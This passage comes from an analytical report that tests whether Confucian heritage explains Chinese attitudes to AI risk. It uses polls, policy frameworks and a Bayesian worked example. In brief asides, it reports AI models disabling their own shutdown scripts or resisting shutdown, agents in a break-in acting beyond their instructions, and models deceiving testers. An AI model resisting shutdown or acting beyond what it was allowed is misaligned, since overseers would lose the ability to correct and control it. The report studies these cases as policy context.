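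Of the same people, 86.0% thought large models would be good for society, so at least 19% must have expected good effects and wanted a pause anyway. In all, 90.8% supported mandatory ethics and safety rules for every large model used in public-facing services, including 81.4% of those who worked on large models. Pollsters who ask only about benefits will miss this combination of optimism and caution.

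### Did the gap with the United States narrow?

Chinese optimism about AI rose between 2022 and 2025, while regulators and leaders paid more attention to loss of control. If official warnings influenced the public, optimism should have fallen. The only long series that could show such a fall comes from the polling company Ipsos, which has asked the same questions in many countries since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces its results. In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. By the spring of 2025, the Chinese share had risen to about 87% and the American share was still below 45%, so the gap remained above 40 points.

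Chinese opinion thus became more favorable in the years when TC260 wrote its first safety framework and Chinese scientists signed most of their warnings. The public and the experts moved in opposite directions despite sharing a heritage. DeepSeek released R1 two months before Ipsos did its 2025 fieldwork in March and April, which gave the public an obvious reason for enthusiasm. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose in Europe over the same three years, by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

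The series has two weaknesses here. Ipsos gave the 2025 Chinese figures to Stanford separately, and they may not appear in its own reports. The fieldwork also came before the strongest official texts: version 2.0 of the safety framework, Xi's Shanghai speech and the *Qiushi* article on human survival. A year later, most people in China still saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and 77% expected it to help the economy (Ipsos, 2026). A 2027 poll would better test whether the leaders' new language had any effect.

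No pollster has asked people in China the same question about AI catastrophe often enough to reveal a trend. In the United States, YouGov found that the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose during 2025.

### Confucian heritage, income or growth?

China and the United States differ in many ways besides heritage, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of heritage. Surveys of many countries are more useful because they can include rich democracies with a Confucian heritage and fast-growing economies without one.

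The most relevant data come from *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, for which GlobeScan asked people in 33 markets in July and August 2025 how serious a problem they considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan published the share of Generation Z, the youngest adults, who answered "very serious". The table adds Ipsos figures from the AI Index on how many adults trust their government to regulate AI responsibly.

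| Country | Confucian heritage | Young adults who call AI's dangers "very serious" | Adults who trust their government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | 13% | No figure |
| Japan | Yes | 12% | 32% |
| South Korea | Yes | 21% | 46% |
| Singapore | Yes | 30% | 81% |
| Indonesia | No | 39% | 76% |
| Mexico | No | 33% | 67% |
| India | No | 40% | 65% |
| United States | No | 40% | 31% |

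In this table, people in every Confucian-heritage country are less worried than people in the other countries. The full list also supports the moderate claim, though less strongly. The four Confucian-heritage countries in the table, plus Vietnam and Hong Kong (both 19%), have an unweighted average of 19%, compared with 27% for the other 27 markets.

But many countries without a Confucian heritage have equally low figures. Thailand is at 12%, Italy at 13%, the Netherlands at 16%, and France and Sweden at 18%. Germany, Portugal, Spain, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Italy average 18%, slightly less than the Confucian-heritage group. Even if Confucianism explains the low figure among young Koreans, something else must explain it among young Italians. Singapore has the same figure as Britain. The contrast between a calm East and an anxious West depends heavily on using the United States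 to represent the West, and the United States is tied with India for the highest figure.

Small differences between these numbers mean little. GlobeScan interviewed fewer than 1,000 people of all ages in the average market, so its samples of young adults were smaller still. Its question also didn't define the dangers, so young people may have been thinking of unemployment or deepfakes. If respondents in Japan or China are more reluctant than Americans to choose the strongest answer on a scale, the results would show a gap even between equally worried people.

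Income and growth predict worry no better than heritage does. India and Indonesia have fast-growing economies, and their young people are among the most worried. Japan and the United States are both rich, but their results are nearly opposite. Trust in government does not explain the pattern either. Singaporeans trust their government the most in this table, yet they are more worried than the Japanese, who hardly trust theirs at all.

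Excitement about AI follows a different pattern. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore were also among the most optimistic countries. Three of these five have no Confucian heritage. Japan, which has it, was low in both excitement and nervousness in 2026. Indonesia ranks near the top of one list for excitement and near the top of another for worry, so high excitement does not imply low worry.

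Growth helps more in explaining excitement. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concludes that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". The link may be partly circular, because people who are excited about AI will expect it to help the economy, but older research also suggests a link. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a survey by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was the dominant reaction in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement was dominant in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Koreans stood out for calling AI useful. Singapore is both rich and enthusiastic, so it doesn't fit a simple rule that excitement falls as income rises.

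A 20-country survey by S. Wang, which Brauner and colleagues also describe, included standard scores for national culture, such as individualism, but age, sex and education explained most of the differences in people's attitudes. The KPMG survey, run by researchers at the University of Melbourne, found that differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education. Both can be true, since people within a country may differ from each other much more than national averages differ. Neither result shows how much of the remaining difference is due to Confucianism.

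A 2026 survey is relevant to Song's idea of AIs as companions and to Joi Ito's similar argument about Japan. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries, not including China, how excited they were about using AI for companionship. More than 20% were "extremely excited" in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates, but very few were in Japan. Japan's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that its traditions prepare people to welcome artificial companions, although Japan also had the highest share of respondents who said they didn't know.

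### Enthusiasm and fear in the same person

Many of these polls measure something other than fear. Brauner and colleagues mention a study by Sindermann and colleagues in which a Chinese sample accepted AI more readily than a German one but feared it no less. Someone who saw only the acceptance scores would have wrongly concluded that the Chinese participants were less afraid.

Brauner and colleagues showed 60 people in China and 52 in Germany short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade. Each participant saw 15 descriptions from a set of 71 and rated the risk, benefit and overall value of each. The researchers calculated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings predicted overall value, with weights further from zero meaning a stronger influence. The weights were −0.46 for risk and +0.48 for benefit among the Chinese participants, and −0.34 and +0.72 among the Germans. The Chinese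 participants were more optimistic overall, but they gave risk nearly as much weight as benefit, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Both groups were small and recruited because they were easy to reach, so the result may not hold for either country as a whole. Still, it is evidence against the idea that Chinese optimists simply ignore risk.

Even a small change in wording can affect survey results. In 2025 about 87% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI had more benefits than "drawbacks", but only 69% told KPMG that the benefits outweighed the "risks". The surveys used different samples, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

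People in China may also be careful about what they tell pollsters. The government promotes AI as a national project, so optimism is the safe answer. Corvino and Li promised anonymity but collected WeChat IDs in order to pay people, and they admit they could not fully control for respondents' fear of the authorities. They think the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the most political. Yet the students' most common worry was surveillance, which is a more sensitive subject in China than extinction. Students who were willing to name surveillance probably didn't hide a fear of superintelligence. The problem is likely to be worse for polls that ask whether people trust AI, since in China that can sound like asking whether they trust the state.

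### The "last bus"

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that visible enthusiasm can come from fear, which is another reason to distrust the figures. It starts with the reform of state-owned enterprises in the 1990s, in which more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The losses were concentrated in the northeast, where state employers had often provided housing, medical care and schools as well as wages. Meanwhile, people on the southeastern coast became rich. Those who had done well, and many who had not, concluded that the unemployed were lazy or had failed to adapt. Officials encouraged this view by describing each reform as inevitable and urging people to seize new opportunities.

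The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend because they believe anyone who misses it will be left behind forever. According to the essay, the pattern appeared in crazes for learning English and then programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands, including retirees, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

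These people will probably tell a pollster that AI is beneficial whether they are excited about it or afraid of becoming obsolete. The author cites figures that fit this reading: 95% of Chinese respondents in one survey were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs. But someone can expect AI to replace other people's jobs and be cheerful about it. To test the argument, a pollster would have to ask separately whether people find AI useful, whether they feel free to avoid it, and what they think will happen to them if they do. A survey could also check whether enthusiasm is higher among people whose families lived through the layoffs.

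If the argument is right, much of the apparent optimism reflects recent economic history and not inherited philosophy, which weakens the case for the moderate claim. But it provides no evidence that people in China secretly fear catastrophe, because someone can queue for OpenClaw out of fear of losing their job without worrying about catastrophe.

The argument does suggest one way people could dismiss a catastrophe without feeling safe. The author thinks Americans call for a pause because they believe society can still steer the technology, whereas laid-off Chinese workers learned that they had no such choice. The 29.5% who told Zeng's team that a pause would have no effect may have felt the same way. Yet most Chinese respondents are not fatalists about AI policy, since more than 85% wanted rules for AI in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

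## Culture against the other explanations

China's heritage hardly changed after 2017, so something else must have set off the rise in frontier-risk engagement. Writers on Chinese AI policy propose five main causes. Each implies something about when engagement should have risen and what people should have talked about.

| Proposed cause | When engagement should rise | What people should talk about |
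|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the frontier | From about the end of 2024, as Chinese models came within months of American ones | Dangers from China's own models, and tests before release |
| Standing abroad | Around summits, and whenever foreign governments care about the subject | Cooperation, the United Nations, help for poorer countries |
| A party-state that prizes control | Early, however weak Chinese technology is | Anything the party cannot command, starting with political speech |
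| Internationally connected scientists | After each turn in the Western debate, among experts before officials | Western concepts, such as red lines and models that deceive their testers |
| Alarm at particular foreign models | In jumps, after Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in that July | Cyberattacks, infrastructure and the conduct of American companies |

### The warnings of 2023

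The best Chinese models were far behind the best American ones in 2023, so nearness to the frontier cannot explain that year's warnings. These included Zeng Yi's signatures, the Chinese ambassador's speech at the United Nations, the first IDAIS statement and the Bletchley Declaration.

Someone could revise the frontier explanation to say that what mattered in 2023 was how fast the world's best models were improving, wherever their developers lived. That is plausible, but it would explain alarm in California just as well, and it does not depend on China's distance from those models.

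Contact with Western researchers explains the scientists' part of this record well, since Zeng was responding to texts that Western organizations had written. Diplomacy is a poor explanation for that part, because the Chinese government had no obvious use for a professor's signature on a call for a pause it had never proposed. Diplomacy better explains the ambassador's speech and China's attendance at Bletchley. Britain had invited China despite much criticism, and staying away would have left other governments to set the terms.

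Singer and colleagues trace concern about catastrophe among Chinese technical experts back to at least the late 2010s. They find that it entered policy with the 2021 ethical norms, which came from the advisory body that Xue Lan chaired. But a party that prizes control would probably have wanted the clause on human control anyway, so the clause doesn't show whether it came from the experts' concern or the party's interest in control.

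### Nearness to the frontier

Writing in DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group gives the clearest version of the frontier explanation. She writes that while Chinese models lagged, officials thought detailed rules for particular applications were enough and saw existential risk as less imminent than some Western researchers did. Singer and colleagues suggest that China's distance from the frontier might matter to the party because internet controls keep foreign AI products away from most citizens, so a Chinese model that went wrong would cause China's leaders more trouble than an American one.

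If this is right, concern should have grown soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and there are some signs that it did. In March China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said AI could open Pandora's box. In April the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated much of this in July 2026. So Li Qiang's mild speech in the summer of 2025 was not the leadership's only response to that year's progress. But the phrases that Singer and colleagues quote from the session do not mention loss of control, and Ding Xuexiang had already spoken of Pandora's box on January 21, probably too early for R1 to have influenced him.

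Official texts also seem to take some of their examples of AI failures from the United States, which is evidence against the view that officials worry mainly about Chinese models. At least one case of misbehavior in TC260's 2026 framework probably refers to OpenAI's agents, and CAICT took its example of a model resisting shutdown from an American experiment.

Lu also gives a diplomatic motive. As Chinese models catch up, leaders have more reason to show foreign governments and customers that they share international worries. She mentions the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for red lines in 2025. On her account, engagement should have risen after R1 whether officials had become more frightened or simply had more to sell, so we can't tell which happened from the dates alone.

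### What China gains abroad

Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on the US National Security Council, describes in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* how President Biden's officials pushed AI safety onto the leaders' agenda. He says Beijing was unreceptive at first but became willing to talk after realizing that the world expected the two strongest countries to show leadership and that talking had little downside.

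Events in 2025 count against a narrow version of the diplomatic explanation, in which China discussed AI safety to please the United States. According to Gewirtz, Vice President Vance and other senior American officials openly mocked AI safety, so China could no longer please Washington by discussing it. If that had been the main reward, Chinese officials should have lost interest. Instead, TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle that September. A broader version of the explanation is still possible, because China had other foreign audiences.

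The most important of those audiences is now the developing world. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology. These governments do not seem to be asking for warnings about losing control of AI. Asia Society reports that in more than 1,500 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI that month, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. A leader who wanted only to please such governments would talk about training places and open models. Xi mostly did, so diplomacy accounts well for the speech as a whole, but not for his added sentence on loss of control.

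A diplomatic motive could explain either answer to the American labs' call for a slowdown in September 2026, so the answer China gave is no evidence of one. Endorsing the call might have made China look responsible, and rejecting it made China look independent. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), in The News International, quotes Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". Later that month Xi and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but not on slowing anything down, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

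### The party's attachment to control

Matt Sheehan, speaking with Gewirtz on ChinaTalk, sees a pattern in how China governs new technology, which he calls "control, harness, govern". Officials first secure political control over information, then spread the technology through the economy, and finally deal with its wider social effects. For AI, the first phase ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Sheehan thinks the third phase was just beginning in 2026, with rules on humanlike AI that address addiction and harm to minors.

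Sheehan's timetable fits the binding rules much better than the frameworks. TC260 wrote in 2024 about an AI seizing control. By then, according to the timetable, the government had moved on to harnessing AI and was not yet worrying about the consequences. The framework was voluntary, so it may have been a way to think about a later problem without slowing anyone down.

The attachment to control is most obvious in an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. The first of the six risks it lists is that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen was referring to hostile people who use AI to invent political rumors. An AI with aims of its own would also threaten the party's command, but Chen put the threat from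 people first.

It is less clear whether a love of control should make officials anxious or calm. Gewirtz says that no regime he can think of plans for worst cases as obsessively as the party under Xi, which suggests anxiety. Lily Kuo suggests the opposite in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). She writes that Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop, while Beijing could simply switch it off, shut down the internet and detain those responsible. Which view fits a given official depends on whether that official believes a shutdown would still work. The third version of TC260's framework describes models that disable their own shutdown scripts, so at least some officials doubt that it would.

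The party's desire for control can explain why officials kept using the phrase "human control", and perhaps why each advance in AI disturbed them more than it would have disturbed other governments. But the party valued control as much in 2017 as in 2026, so this desire, like heritage, cannot explain why officials wrote so much more about the danger in 2026 than in 2023.

### What the scientists supplied

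Ideas from abroad explain much of what the official texts contain, including CnAISDA's founding document. After the party's Third Plenum in July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety, an official from Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily that China should research "frontier safety technology". On the sidelines of the Shanghai conference two years later, a leading safety researcher joked to one of Asia Society's writers that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

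Officials adopted much of the scientists' vocabulary but left out most of their demands, such as mandatory tests and independent audits. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow, but do not require, developers to commission outside safety assessments. Singer and colleagues conclude that foreign ideas about safety spread when they complement a country's interests rather than challenge them. So the scientists could supply the arguments, but other causes determined which ones the government used.

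The scientists' warnings don't explain the timing very well either. Yao and Zeng were saying much the same in 2023 as in 2026, and several of the people who warned had advised the government throughout. If their arguments had been enough, leaders could have spoken about loss of control three years earlier. An idea may take about three years to move up through a bureaucracy, but nobody proposed that figure in advance.

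### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

Sheehan calls Anthropic's Mythos "the bomb that scrambles this equation". His contacts disagreed about how the party reacted to it. Some said officials saw it as just another cybersecurity problem, like those they had handled for years, and others said officials seemed badly shaken. By August, Stan (2026) was reporting in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China privately feared this closed model, which it had no access to. Chen Yixin named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in his essay, and wrote that "AI versus AI" was becoming normal in cybersecurity.

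Foreign models cannot have started the Chinese discussion of loss of control. TC260 had published two frameworks before anyone in China had heard of Mythos, and Xi had raised the dangers of future technologies in January 2026. Much of the recorded fear of foreign models was also about a different danger. Chen feared a weapon in American hands, and one can fear a weapon without thinking that its owner will lose control of it. The Hugging Face break-in is more likely to have caused fear of escape, because the agents did things nobody had told them to do. It probably came too late to influence Xi's speech, but it did influence the party press and the framework of that September.

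In 2026 this cause also overlaps with nearness to the frontier. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed out that if Chinese labs are nine months behind, one of them will have its own Mythos in nine months. An official could worry about Mythos as an American weapon or as a preview of Chinese models. The rules that follow should show which worry was stronger. Fear of American hackers would lead mainly to better defenses for Chinese networks, while fear of Chinese models would lead to tests and limits for Chinese developers. There is evidence of both. Chen asked for stronger infrastructure security, and the May 2026 guidelines on agents address Chinese developers and say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

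Contact with foreign scientists is the most convincing explanation for developments in 2023, while progress in Chinese and American AI best explains the growth in official attention since 2025. The desire for international standing probably affected where officials spoke more than what they believed.

### Krikke's restatement

Culture could still suppress concern. Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, argues that it does in the Asia Times commentary that contrasts Western paranoia with Chinese pragmatism. In his view, Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists have long seen intelligence as continuous with nature rather than as a rival to humanity, so people in China see technology as an extension of human order. He says Western thinkers have celebrated progress since the Enlightenment but also felt guilty about it, as in *Frankenstein* and the reaction to the Manhattan Project.

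Krikke's second argument has little to do with the classics. He says Chinese calm reflects trust in institutions that have already steered the country through industrialization. He thinks Western critics have less reason for trust because the private companies that build their AI answer to shareholders. Someone could accept all of this and conclude that Chinese calm comes from recent growth and a strong state. People without a Confucian tradition might feel the same way under a government with the same record.

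Krikke offers no survey or other measurement for either argument. He starts from an open letter, signed mostly by Western intellectuals, that called for a ban or moratorium on superintelligence. But China Daily's editors used such a letter, possibly the same one, to introduce Zeng Yi's case for going slowly. If the demand were as foreign to Chinese thinking as Krikke suggests, a People's Daily commentator probably would not have interviewed Zeng about it.

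His second argument is easier to test than his first. If trust in institutions keeps people calm about AI, people in China who trust the government less should worry more, and a visible failure by regulators should raise concern. The comparison between Singapore and Japan counts against his argument, because worry was higher in the country with more trust. But the pattern might still hold among people within one country.

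### Shallow engagement, unusual elites and the question of form

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply to the Chinese record in at least three ways. One is that the engagement is shallow, or that officials engage for strategic reasons. Plenty of evidence supports this. Asia Society's contacts said that regulators still care mainly about political content and that loss of control is largely absent from the labs' priorities. Chinese labs think of AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", which sounds much less threatening than a superintelligence. Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 framework about its safety passages, and they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought of it.

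That last answer suggests indecision more than strategy. Sheehan also explains the labs' behavior without appealing to culture. Chinese labs must already run many compulsory tests, so they add few voluntary ones, while American labs have faced little regulation and put more effort into voluntary testing. Shallow engagement would therefore support the cultural explanation only if engagement were deeper in a country with similar rules but a different heritage.

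People can test whether the engagement is sincere, as *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) shows for climate change. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers did not always take the danger seriously but reached a turning point in the late 2000s and now genuinely believe in it. In Chan's view, China is not building solar panels only to import less oil and gas, because it has abundant coal and energy security alone would not make it work so hard to burn less of it. The equivalent for AI would be a burdensome rule that neither censorship nor diplomacy could explain, such as a ban on releasing open models that can copy themselves. China has not adopted one. If it does, defenders of this reply should concede the point. If they would call that rule strategic as well, their reply fits any outcome and does not need an answer.

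Another reply is that the scientists and officials who warn of catastrophe are unusual people. This is probably true, and researchers could test it by putting the same questions about catastrophe to Chinese scientists who trained abroad and to equally senior ones who never left. A large difference between the two groups would support the reply.

Calm persists outside this group. In October 2026, a month before *Qiushi* warned about human survival, the novelist Liu Cixin told People's Daily that the future of Earth's civilization "may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful". Chen (2026) reports in *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* that Liu reasoned that humans have limited intelligence and strength, and that evolution prepared them for the Earth and not for the universe. His calm would survive any improvement in AI, as the cultural explanation requires. But he reasons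 from evolution and space travel, and some Western technologists have welcomed machine successors for the same reasons.

The last reply, the claim about form, can be tested only if someone says beforehand which expressions would count. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu expects AI to lead either to communism or to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a Polish video game in which a few corporations own nearly everything. He says he keeps working only because other companies would automate his job anyway, and complains that "everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves". His main fear is concentrated power, which this report does not count as catastrophe. Still, he was writing for Chinese readers about something that plainly troubled him, and he took his images from European sources,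 Marx and the game.

If a defender says that heritage influences something deeper than the choice of images, the claim fits any text. Cultural explanations in general have this problem, as a rival account of Chinese culture shows. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) stresses shame, national insecurity and a deep cynicism about human nature, in which people are "by default out to get you". alkjash, who left China at four, presents these as intuitions drawn from family and Chinese media. People with that outlook should find it easy to imagine a treacherous machine, whereas Krikke's harmonious Confucians should find it hard. With both accounts available, a writer can explain either alarm or calm as typically Chinese.

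An inexpensive survey could test alkjash's claim that national insecurity makes people reject foreign warnings. It could attribute the same warning to a Chinese scientist for half the respondents and to an American scientist for the rest. A big difference between the two groups' responses would suggest that some of the apparent calm comes from distrust of the United States rather than from views about nature or machines.

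### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose someone gives equal probability to the strong claim, the moderate claim and the view that culture has no effect on the level of concern. (The claim about form is compatible with the third view because it doesn't involve any effect on the level of concern.) They then learn that China's leaders have warned about loss of control and that the Chinese public has remained much more favorable to AI than the American public. How much should this evidence change their probabilities? All the probabilities in this example are invented.

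| | Strong claim | Moderate claim | No cultural effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of leaders' warnings | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a lasting gap in public opinion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product of the two chances | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| **Resulting probability** | **3%** | **67%** | **30%** |
| Product if growth or censorship would also produce the gap (0.7 in place of 0.3) | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
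| **Resulting probability** | **2%** | **48%** | **50%** |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. Each view's probability is the product of the chances of the two observations under that view, divided by the sum of these products for all three views. The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal. For the moderate claim, this gives 0.40/(0.018 + 0.40 + 0.18), or about 67%.

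The leaders' warnings account for nearly all of the drop in the strong claim's probability. On their own they would cut it from 33% to just under 2%, leaving the moderate claim at 45% and no effect at 54%. They hardly help to choose between those two, because leaders might well speak up under either. That choice depends on how likely the gap in public opinion would be if culture had no effect. If that likelihood is 0.3, the moderate claim is more than twice as probable as no effect. At two thirds the two are equally probable, and at 0.7 the moderate claim is slightly less probable.

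More warnings from Chinese leaders would therefore do little to settle the moderate claim. It would be more useful to find out whether growth, censorship and recent history can produce such a gap without Confucian influence. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) gives a reason to choose the higher number, since the "last bus" mentality could produce enthusiasm by itself. High enthusiasm in Indonesia, which has no Confucian heritage, is another reason. The 0.8 for the moderate claim may also be too high, because the long-running polls do not ask about catastrophe.

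Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the observations are independent under each view. If the moderate claim is true, for example, the chance of an opinion gap must be the same whether or not leaders issued warnings. This is doubtful in China, where the same government issues the warnings, promotes AI to the public and censors the discussion. Suppose that governments that warn about AI also tend to promote it heavily, so that under the no-effect view the chance of a gap given the warnings is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The probability of no effect would then rise from 30% to 42%, and that of the moderate claim would fall to 56%. Warnings could also frighten the public and narrow the gap, which would change the probabilities in another direction.

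Treating several polls as separate evidence is a worse mistake. If growth explains the gap in one poll, it probably explains the same gap in another, so the second poll adds little evidence. Yet updating on it with the same likelihoods of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would raise the probability of the moderate claim from 67% to 82%.

### Other Confucian-heritage societies

Comparing China with other Confucian-heritage societies would help to separate causes that China combines. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan share much of the heritage but are democracies, so low concern there could not come from one-party rule or its censors. Vietnam has a ruling communist party but no labs near the frontier, so it would help to show how much the technology matters. Researchers would need to pair each society with one that has a different heritage but similar income, growth and AI industry, and ask about catastrophe in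 the same words everywhere. They would also have to consider each society's history. Gewirtz wonders whether Japan worries more about AI because it has suffered an attack with sarin, a nerve gas. If so, the memory of that attack could hide a cultural tendency to worry less. If concern were lower in all these societies than in their partners, the evidence for the moderate claim would be much stronger than China alone can provide, but if it were lower only in China, heritage would be an unlikely reason.
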